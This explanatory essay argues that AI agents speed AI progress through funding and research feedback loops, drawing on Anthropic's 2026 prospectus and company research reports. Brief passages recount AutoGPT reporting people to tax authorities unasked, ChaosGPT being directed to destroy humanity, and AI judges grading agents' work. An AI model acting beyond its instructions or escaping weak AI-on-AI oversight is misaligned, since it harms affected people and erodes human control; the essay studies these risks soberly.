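# How AI agents could speed up AI progress by attracting funding and assisting research

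## Agents, general capabilities and the two feedback loops

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Even an agent too weak to cause a catastrophe can bring one nearer by speeding up AI progress. Useful agents attract funding, which pays for stronger models. Agents also do some of the work of AI research, so the stronger models arrive sooner. If one of those models turns out to be dangerous, people may have had less time to prepare for it.

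The argument is about speed, and it goes through even if every agent involved is harmless and does exactly what its user asked.

### The terms

An AI agent might be asked to fix a shop's checkout page that adds the tax twice. It searches for the code that computes the tax, changes a line and runs the tests. If one of them now fails, it changes another line and runs the tests again. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, the model would answer once and stop. The *scaffold*, the software around the model, keeps it going by supplying its prompts (written instructions), storing notes, connecting the tools and starting the next step.

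A scaffold for a large language model (LLM) can be as simple as a script that adds "Let's think step by step" to each question, an example Stephen Fowler gives in *Scaffolded LLMs* (2023). The script improves the model's answers but doesn't create an agent. For that, the software has to call the model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. In the definition of the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, somebody has written that goal in ordinary language, and the system stores it in a form people can read.

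*General capabilities* means skill across many kinds of task. If a developer adds a page of tax rules to the scaffold, the agent gets better at this shop's checkout but at very little else. A new model that is better at tracing a fault through unfamiliar code will probably also be better at finding a flaw in a proof or a contract, which is a gain in general capabilities.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. The checkout repair uses a little compute for a few minutes, while training the underlying model took a very large number of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and that the other 90% went on experimental work that didn't directly shape a released model.

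*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives more capability from the same compute. One way to measure it is to estimate how much training compute a developer would need today to match an old model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year if the pace was even. They call this a simple yardstick. It tracks how well a model predicts text, which is not a direct measure of what the model can do for a user, and methods that help at GPT-2's size may help more or less at the size of a current model.

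### The funding loop and the research loop

The *funding loop* runs through customers and investors:

1. Agents become useful enough, or look promising enough, that people put money into them.
2. Some of that money reaches the companies that develop AI models.
3. The companies buy compute and data, and hire staff.
4. With these they train models that have stronger general capabilities.
5. Developers build better agents on the stronger models, and more people pay.

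This loop can fail at any of these links. At the first, customers may try an agent, find that they have to check everything it does, and cancel. Investors will fund a promising product without revenue, but only for a limited time. At the second link, a firm that sells a scaffold for insurance claims on top of a rented model may earn a great deal but pay the model's developer only for usage. The third link depends on how much compute is available to buy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that one growing company can buy more chips without raising their price much. An industry that grows all at once can't count on that. The same economists also list power and capital as possible limits on compute. At the fourth link, each further increase in compute may add less capability than the one before.

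They nonetheless regard the loop as "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of single AI firms, whose revenue pays for more chips and data. That seems right, but a loop can exist and still contribute very little.

The *research loop* runs inside the AI companies, and it needs no customers:

1. Agents do part of the work of AI research, for instance writing the code for an experiment and running it.
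2. Researchers get through more work and find better methods sooner.
3. Developers use those methods in the next model, which has stronger general capabilities than it would otherwise have had by that date.
4. Agents built on the new model do more of the research, or do it better.

The weak point is probably between the first step and the second. If an agent writes code in an hour that would have taken a researcher a day, but the experiment then has to wait for chips and run for a week, the result arrives less than a day sooner. Human judgment can also cause delays, since somebody still has to decide which experiments should get the chips. If agents lack what researchers call taste, more code just means more candidate experiments to sort through.

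Further along, agents can run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If the kernels already run at 50% efficiency, agents can at most double it, however much labour they supply. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Good data may also run short at the third link.

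The research loop could also continue while general capabilities lag behind, because it only needs models to get better at AI research. The economists who describe this case admit that it separates the two too neatly, because a model that gets better at optimising algorithms is likely to get better at other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and some of the gain may extend to tasks that are harder to check.

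The two loops also reinforce each other. Revenue from customers buys chips that the research team needs, and better methods make agents cheaper to run and so easier to sell. A shortage that would stall the research loop if it ran alone may therefore ease once enough money comes in, though probably with a delay, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

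### Two other worries about agents

People who worry about agents usually worry about something other than faster AI progress, such as an agent doing harm that nobody asked for. An early, mild case involved AutoGPT, a program from spring 2023 that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent. According to an account that Fowler repeats, a user told it to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it then tried to report them to the British tax authority.

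Agents can also be deliberately misused. Somebody set up a copy of AutoGPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the agent ran a few web searches, found information about the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, and posted a tweet about it. The newsletter treats the episode as a warning that once later agents can do severe harm, only one person needs to ask them to do it.

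The measures that help with these problems do little about acceleration. A developer can confine an agent to a sealed-off computer, log its actions and train it to refuse criminal requests, and the agent will still earn money and write research code. It may well earn more, because customers prefer an agent that stays within its instructions. So even if agents are getting safer, there is still reason to worry about how they affect the pace of AI progress.

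### From Good's argument to AutoGPT

The statistician I. J. Good described a well-known early version of the research loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He concluded that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

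The first step is hard to fault, since it follows from the definition. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues object that each machine may be better at design than the last and still make a smaller advance, if the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. They add that a shortage of some other input, such as compute, could also break the chain. Whether progress speeds up or peters out then depends on how strong the feedback is, and they derive a mathematical condition for this. Good's argument also starts from a machine that outdoes everybody at everything, so it doesn't apply to a program that is fairly good at fixing checkout pages.

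That gap became a practical question in the spring of 2023, when AutoGPT, built by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* (2023) describes how it worked. The user states a goal, and GPT-4 breaks it into tasks, puts them in order and carries them out using plug-ins, such as one for browsing the web. The program records what has happened in a memory outside the model and uses that record to add new tasks or correct old ones. A similar tool, BabyAGI, took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote the code.

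AutoGPT reached number one on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Mowshowitz wrote that it had accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing" by then, though he conceded that a few people found it useful for market research. It strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left jobs unfinished.

Some observers of AI safety were alarmed all the same. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Seth Herd called the ease of turning models into agents "terrible news for capabilities", meaning that capabilities would now advance faster than was safe. A few days later, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), he argued that individuals and small firms could join large ones in advancing the field, because work on scaffolds needs little compute and could be profitable. Fowler also noticed that the barrier to entry was low. Anyone who knew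 English could start adjusting prompts, and a good adjustment could spread quickly because the projects were mostly open source. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, added in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that progress in agents would raise investment in machine learning as a whole, though he was ambivalent about the net effect.

Others welcomed the new tools. Mowshowitz thought people would inevitably turn models into agents, and he preferred that they start with weak models, so that any alarming behaviour would show up while it was still harmless. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents lower the risk, partly because people can give them instructions in plain language and expect them to interpret those instructions with common sense.

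Herd had expected an internet full of busy agents within a year, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. Models turned out to be poor at reasoning step by step until developers trained them specially for it, and agents struggled to read web pages until models could process images. Hobbyists could improve a scaffold over a weekend, but they couldn't fix these problems, which were in the models themselves. The companies that could fix them were, by Herd's account, more interested for a while in better models than in better agents. AutoGPT is therefore good evidence that an agent can attract enormous attention before it is of much use, but it does little to show that cheap tinkering with scaffolds speeds up the whole field.

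### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

AI improving AI is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. The phrase goes back at least to the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the term "erupted on social media" in June 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's code its model Claude was writing.

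By then "recursive self-improvement" had several incompatible meanings. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguished them in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that everyone agrees the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. But *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a June 2026 newsletter in which Clark allows both a "maximalist" version, where a system designs its successor on its own, and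 a "prosaic" one, where AI companies see a compounding speed-up in their productivity.

These definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) can classify the same company differently. If agents write most of a company's code, people choose every experiment, and capabilities grow at the same percentage rate each year, the company has RSI by Musk's definition but not by Lambert's or Favaro and Clark's. If a company has fully automated its research but its advances shrink every year because the easy ideas are gone, it has RSI by Favaro and Clark's definition but not by Lambert's. People who agree on all the facts about either company can therefore still disagree about whether it has RSI. The speed of AI progress doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback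 can begin before any acceleration is visible.

Cunningham and Whitfill abandoned RSI as a technical term. They and their co-authors ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps getting faster through feedback alone, without growth in the labour or compute that people supply from outside.

The funding loop and the research loop can both bring dangerous models nearer without meeting that standard and without an autonomous AI. A shop might pay for an agent to repair its checkout page, while the company that trained the underlying model uses the same agent on its own training code. Even if people sign the contracts, choose the experiments and approve every change, the next model still arrives earlier than it otherwise would.

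## How agents bring money into AI, and what the money buys

A shop that pays for an AI agent to repair its checkout page adds at most a few dollars to the budget for the next model. Outsiders could first see in full how much such payments add up to in October 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts so it could sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires for such a sale, with the market regulator on 26 October and filed amendments with newer figures in November.

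Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. Compute costs also grew, but more slowly than revenue until the summer of 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
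|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | 201% |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.43bn | $5.00bn | 146% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $8.95bn | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | about $9.8bn | 58% |

The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), except those for late 2025, which are the year's totals minus the first half. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the 2025 compute cost as $7.33 billion. The third-quarter revenue comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which notes that that quarter's accounts are unaudited.

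### From a demonstration to paying customers

The funding loop starts when people see what an agent can do. AutoGPT attracted attention in 2023 but little money. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attracted both. Anthropic released an early version in February 2025, and its annualized revenue reached $1 billion by November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The first step in the loop, from showing what the agent could do to earning substantial revenue, therefore took about nine months.

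*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic makes a larger claim in the prospectus, crediting Claude Code with having "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". If that is right, Claude Code also helped Anthropic's competitors, because their customers learned from it what to ask for. But a company selling shares has a strong incentive to call its own product a turning point, and the claim is hard to test.

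Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026. It reads files and operates applications for people who don't write code. Anthropic says these users adopted it faster than programmers adopted Claude Code over the same period after launch. But Rijo reports that users on Claude's enterprise plan who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average, so wide adoption can still bring in little money.

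Coding agents bring in more money than chatbots partly because of how Anthropic charges. Most customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. An agent calls the model many times to complete one request, and each call includes much of what has happened so far. A customer who switches from a chatbot to an agent can therefore spend many times more without making more requests. Usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Observer reports, and existing customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as a year before.

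The share of revenue that comes from coding agents is harder to establish. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, which draws on the news agency AFP, reports only that "much" of it comes from customers who use the models for coding. A rough floor is about 13%, based on Claude Code's annualized revenue of $2.5 billion in February and Anthropic's total revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $19 billion a year.

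The true share is probably well above this floor. Many software firms build their own coding agents on Claude, and their payments for the model don't count as Claude Code revenue. Office workers can't account for much of the rest, because at $75 a month each, it would take nearly 39 million of them to produce nine months of usage-based sales. Most of that money must come from programmers or from companies that run Claude inside their own software. Some of this software will be agents, and some will be customer-service chatbots or programs that summarise documents, but the published figures don't separate them.

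### From revenue to capital

Investors reacted to the revenue within weeks. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, in a round that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped to lead (GIC, 2026). On 28 May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month, according to the announcement GIC published (GIC, 2026).

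The public share sale took longer. Anthropic first submitted its papers confidentially in June and sold the shares in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it was the largest such sale on record. Buyers paid $83 a share for 980 million shares, or $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The banks that ran the sale also had an option to buy more shares, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

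Business partners such as Nvidia and Google also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock privately. Observer describes this as separate from the public sale, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* counts it as part of the offering. The total raised before the banks' option was about $107 billion if Observer is right, or $81.3 billion if Asianet Newsable is.

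Anthropic's valuation rose between May and November mainly because its revenue did. In May investors valued the company at about 20 times its annualised revenue. At the November price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options, which is 22 times the third quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. But both valuations also depended on investors' hopes for future growth, since a price of 20 times revenue only makes sense if revenue keeps growing for years. On the first day of trading the shares rose by another third, to a valuation of around $2 trillion, although Anthropic's sales hadn't changed overnight.

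Anthropic encouraged these hopes. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company in effect put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of knowledge work worldwide in 2025. The article also says Anthropic cites the research firm IDC's forecast that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, but calls that figure probably too low.

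By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had spent surprisingly little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that more cash came in than went out during the first half of the year. So customers were already paying for most of the compute Anthropic used in 2026, and the capital served mainly to make long contracts possible. Between December and June, its cash and short-term investments rose from $20 billion to $131.7 billion, while its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion. A supplier would be unlikely to start building on that scale for a customer that couldn't show it had the money.

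### From capital to compute, and from compute to models

Compute, meaning chips, buildings and electricity, accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, more than staff and everything else combined. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier.

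Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers, or 66 cents after also paying partners' fees and marketing costs. This margin is probably the most important figure in the accounts for the funding loop, because Anthropic put much of the remaining money into research on the next models. Some of the money also went directly into the research loop, since the company's own use of Claude includes its researchers' use of agents.

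However, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and says demand has consistently exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the frequent downtime drove some business customers to competitors. Until new chips arrive, a surge of customers can leave less compute for research, so an agent's success could slow work on the next model.

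New chips take a long time to arrive. Anthropic attributes its good results in spring 2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. It must have placed those orders between late 2024 and mid-2025, when Claude Code was unreleased or a few months old, so revenue from Claude Code can hardly have paid for them. Anthropic ordered because it expected demand to come, and its 2026 revenue will mostly buy compute that arrives in 2027 or later. For example, its first AMD chips are due in 2027, and it expects to pay $125–150 billion for more TPUs, Google-designed AI chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031.

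Short-term commitments are a faster way to get compute, but they are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute this way, about half of the compute it paid for that quarter. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, the company says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, while compute costs rose by more than 75%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. A $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching donations also contributed to the loss.

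On ordinary contracts, one pass through the loop would take around two years, plus training time: about nine months for a new agent to find its market, a few weeks to raise capital, and 12 to 18 months to get the chips. In practice the stages overlap, because developers order chips long before they know whether a product will sell.

The accounts contain the least information about the last link, from compute to better models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, through a lower price and greater efficiency. That makes agents easier to sell, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from extra compute and how much from better methods or a pricing decision. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of how revenue growth turns into capability, the result depends heavily on how fast the returns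 to compute diminish. A developer that has the compute can also choose to delay training. Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so with a powerful new model because of security concerns.

### Chips, power and construction

The premium on short-term compute shows that funding had begun to grow faster than the supply of compute. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* calls building a data centre hard and building chips "maybe the hardest thing in the world", and expects higher prices to end the shortage. If prices do rise, part of any new investment goes to the owners of existing chips without increasing the industry's total compute.

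Anthropic has responded by buying Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. This probably gives it more capacity than any one supplier could provide, but its engineers have to make the same models run well on very different hardware.

Electricity is a second constraint. In April 2026 the head of a cloud infrastructure firm told the *Wall Street Journal* that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. Connecting a large new user to the grid takes time, and someone has to pay for the upgrades. In June the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for such connections, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had promised in February to pay the full cost of grid upgrades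 for its own data centres. That settles who pays, but it doesn't speed up the delivery of equipment such as transformers.

Some developers try to bypass the grid. The *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Observer notes that Reuters could not confirm this.

The lenders' terms also show that how fast the money is spent depends on hardware deliveries, since investors commit it well before the chips are ready. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors promised $34.5 billion of debt to buy TPUs for Anthropic to rent. They release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

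Other companies want the same chips and electricity. In the week Anthropic published its prospectus, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

### Suppliers that invest in their own customer

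Much of Anthropic's capital came from companies that sell it compute. By October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, while Google had invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more. Anthropic has committed to paying Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 and Google's cloud service about $121 billion. Amazon and Google also resell Claude and compete with it, and Microsoft resells it too. Hindustan Times reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

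Lenders also fund some of the chips Anthropic uses. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

Critics call such arrangements circular. If Google gives Anthropic money and Anthropic spends it on Google's chips, Google can report a large sale and Anthropic can report rapid expansion even if nobody else wants Anthropic's products. Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, replies that customers clearly do want them. So many people use Claude Code that Anthropic limits how much they can use it, and no arrangement between cloud companies could produce that demand.

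The accounts mostly support Ojha. From January 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic spent about $26 billion on compute and took in about $38 billion in revenue, so revenue more than covered compute, though not all of its other costs. In 2025 alone, however, it spent $2.7 billion more on compute than it took in, and investors had to cover the difference. Money from suppliers helped keep Anthropic running until agents became a large business, and since then it has mainly supported orders for the future.

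But some of the customers may be spending investors' money too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised more than $2 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, on annualised revenue of around $900 million, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. When a start-up pays a model developer with investors' money, the revenue is real, but the developer would lose it if investors lost faith in agents. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the company doesn't name them, so it's not known how much of its revenue depends on investors in this way.

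### How much of the money follows agents

Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast before the company had a coding agent to sell. It multiplied by more than nine in 2024, by twelve in 2025, and by thirteen between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The release of Claude Code in February 2025 is not obvious from these growth rates alone.

This makes it hard to credit agents with the whole increase, but they may still have kept the growth going. Multiplying revenue by nine took an extra $345 million in 2024, whereas in 2026 the company added more than $30 billion in nine months. Growth on that scale needs customers who can spend far more than before. An agent can use tokens all night, so its usage isn't limited by how many chatbot answers a person can read in a day.

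Chatbots certainly contributed. Fixed-price subscriptions are part of the 21% of revenue that isn't billed by usage, but billing doesn't cleanly separate chatbots from agents, because some subscribers use Claude Code and some of the software that pays for Claude by usage is a chatbot. The distinction between chatbots and agents is also fading. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so that a user can move from a question to a long task in the same conversation.

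Competition explains why Anthropic spends the money better than it explains why Anthropic receives it. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs (connections that let software call a model) and OpenAI receives 31%. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, based the estimate partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Because the two companies share most of that market, either could lose a great deal of business if the other released a better model. Poor earnings evidently don't make a developer stop spending, since Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

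Agents seem mainly to have increased the amount of money going into AI, which expectations and rivalry were already attracting before agents sold well. Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned in each year from 2023 to 2025 (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), and investors covered the gap. Without Claude Code, it would probably have kept spending more than it earned for some time, but on a smaller scale, because investors would have been unlikely to back commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars after seeing revenue of only a few hundred million.

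The benefits of AI to customers are less clear than their spending on it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported that AI had some effect on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier. If that share stays flat, some of the other firms may eventually spend less on AI.

However, the survey measures a share of firms, while Anthropic's revenue depends on a fairly small number of heavy users. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, and about 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000. The companies that spend the most could all belong to the 37%. Or they may be spending heavily without being able to measure any profit, as firms often do with new tools, and may cancel when budgets tighten. The growth in customers' spending fits both explanations.

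### Whether the revenue will cover the bill

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $67.8 billion in revenue the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic can pay for that first year. The cash and investments it held in June and the proceeds from its public share sale total about $211 billion, three times the amount due. Paying for the later years depends on revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Excluding the first year, that averages about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need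 about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its present rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in possible payments, because those agreements set no fixed amount.

Anthropic is not certain to triple over several years, even though it has just grown thirteenfold in one. Its growth from one quarter to the next fell from about 140% in the spring of 2026 to 47% in the summer, and the company warned investors that growth might slow sharply. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said early in 2026 that if a developer orders compute for tenfold revenue growth in a year and revenue grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt".

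Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own commitments. Many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, while Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. One large exception is a lease of computing power from SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can end starting in 2027 with 90 days' notice. About 80% of an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion in commitments either could not be cancelled or would be owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

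Investors were nervous about this when Anthropic's shares went on sale. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, had fallen 4.4% in a week, and the fund manager Gavin Ezekowitz suggested to Moran that the market might be leaving behind a period of "investment in compute at any cost". Buyers still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company had to sell.

If investors were too hopeful, the funding loop would slow down and many of them would lose money, but the chips that suppliers had already installed would remain. Other developers could presumably rent them, perhaps for much less than Anthropic had agreed to pay, and use them to train models, so the investment could still lead to stronger models sooner.

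## What agents do in AI research and how much time they save

To build a better model, researchers need chips, but they also have to decide what to try, write the code, run the experiments, prepare the training data and interpret the results. The research loop depends on how much of this work agents can take over and how much sooner the whole job is done as a result. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measured their own staff using their own products.

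### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

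The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity. The share of lines Claude writes is also a poor guide to its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning working out what a program should do, give Claude a paragraph of instructions and read through the result. All of the code then counts as Claude's, although the engineer did much of the thinking.

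Agents had also become good at tracing faults. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when a person would normally need two or three days. As judged by another instance of Claude, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% of sessions to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

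People still set the goals and reviewed much of the code. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. By then agents were producing changes faster than people could review them. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tried this automated reviewer on its old code, the tool caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which engineers had missed.

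### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research exercise. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

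The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Engineers will usually have removed the obvious waste from code that runs on thousands of expensive chips. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

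Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents more freedom. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute.

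But the agents ran for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers worked. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production. So the agents did very well at finding a high-scoring method, but somebody still had to check whether it was useful elsewhere.

Agents also do routine research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) classified the text that its researchers' agents produced between January and August 2026. Code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

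OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in records going back to January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of agent output a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The last two figures measure effort, so they rise even when an agent runs all night without making progress.

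### Making training data and environments

Much less is known about what agents do with training data. OpenAI's categories, borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, put code and datasets together under "build", so it isn't clear how much of the agents' work went into data.

Models learn partly by practising in *environments*. An environment combines a task with a way of checking whether the model has done it, such as a broken program to fix and a set of tests. Environments are mostly software, so an agent that writes good code can presumably help build many of them.

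Knowing which environments are worth building is harder. Developers can use most environments directly as tests, so an agent can quickly see whether practice has raised the score. But Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, doubts that a higher score reliably means better performance on other work, especially building models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter *Interconnects*, he says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, above all without making the model worse at something else. An agent that watches one score can miss that kind of damage. Lambert argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures at once.

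### Judging the results

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI to judge whether their agents have succeeded. Anthropic has Claude rate Claude's coding sessions, and OpenAI uses an automated classifier. There may be no practical alternative, because no person could read that many sessions, but if the AI judge misses the same errors as the agent, it will pass work that an expert would reject.

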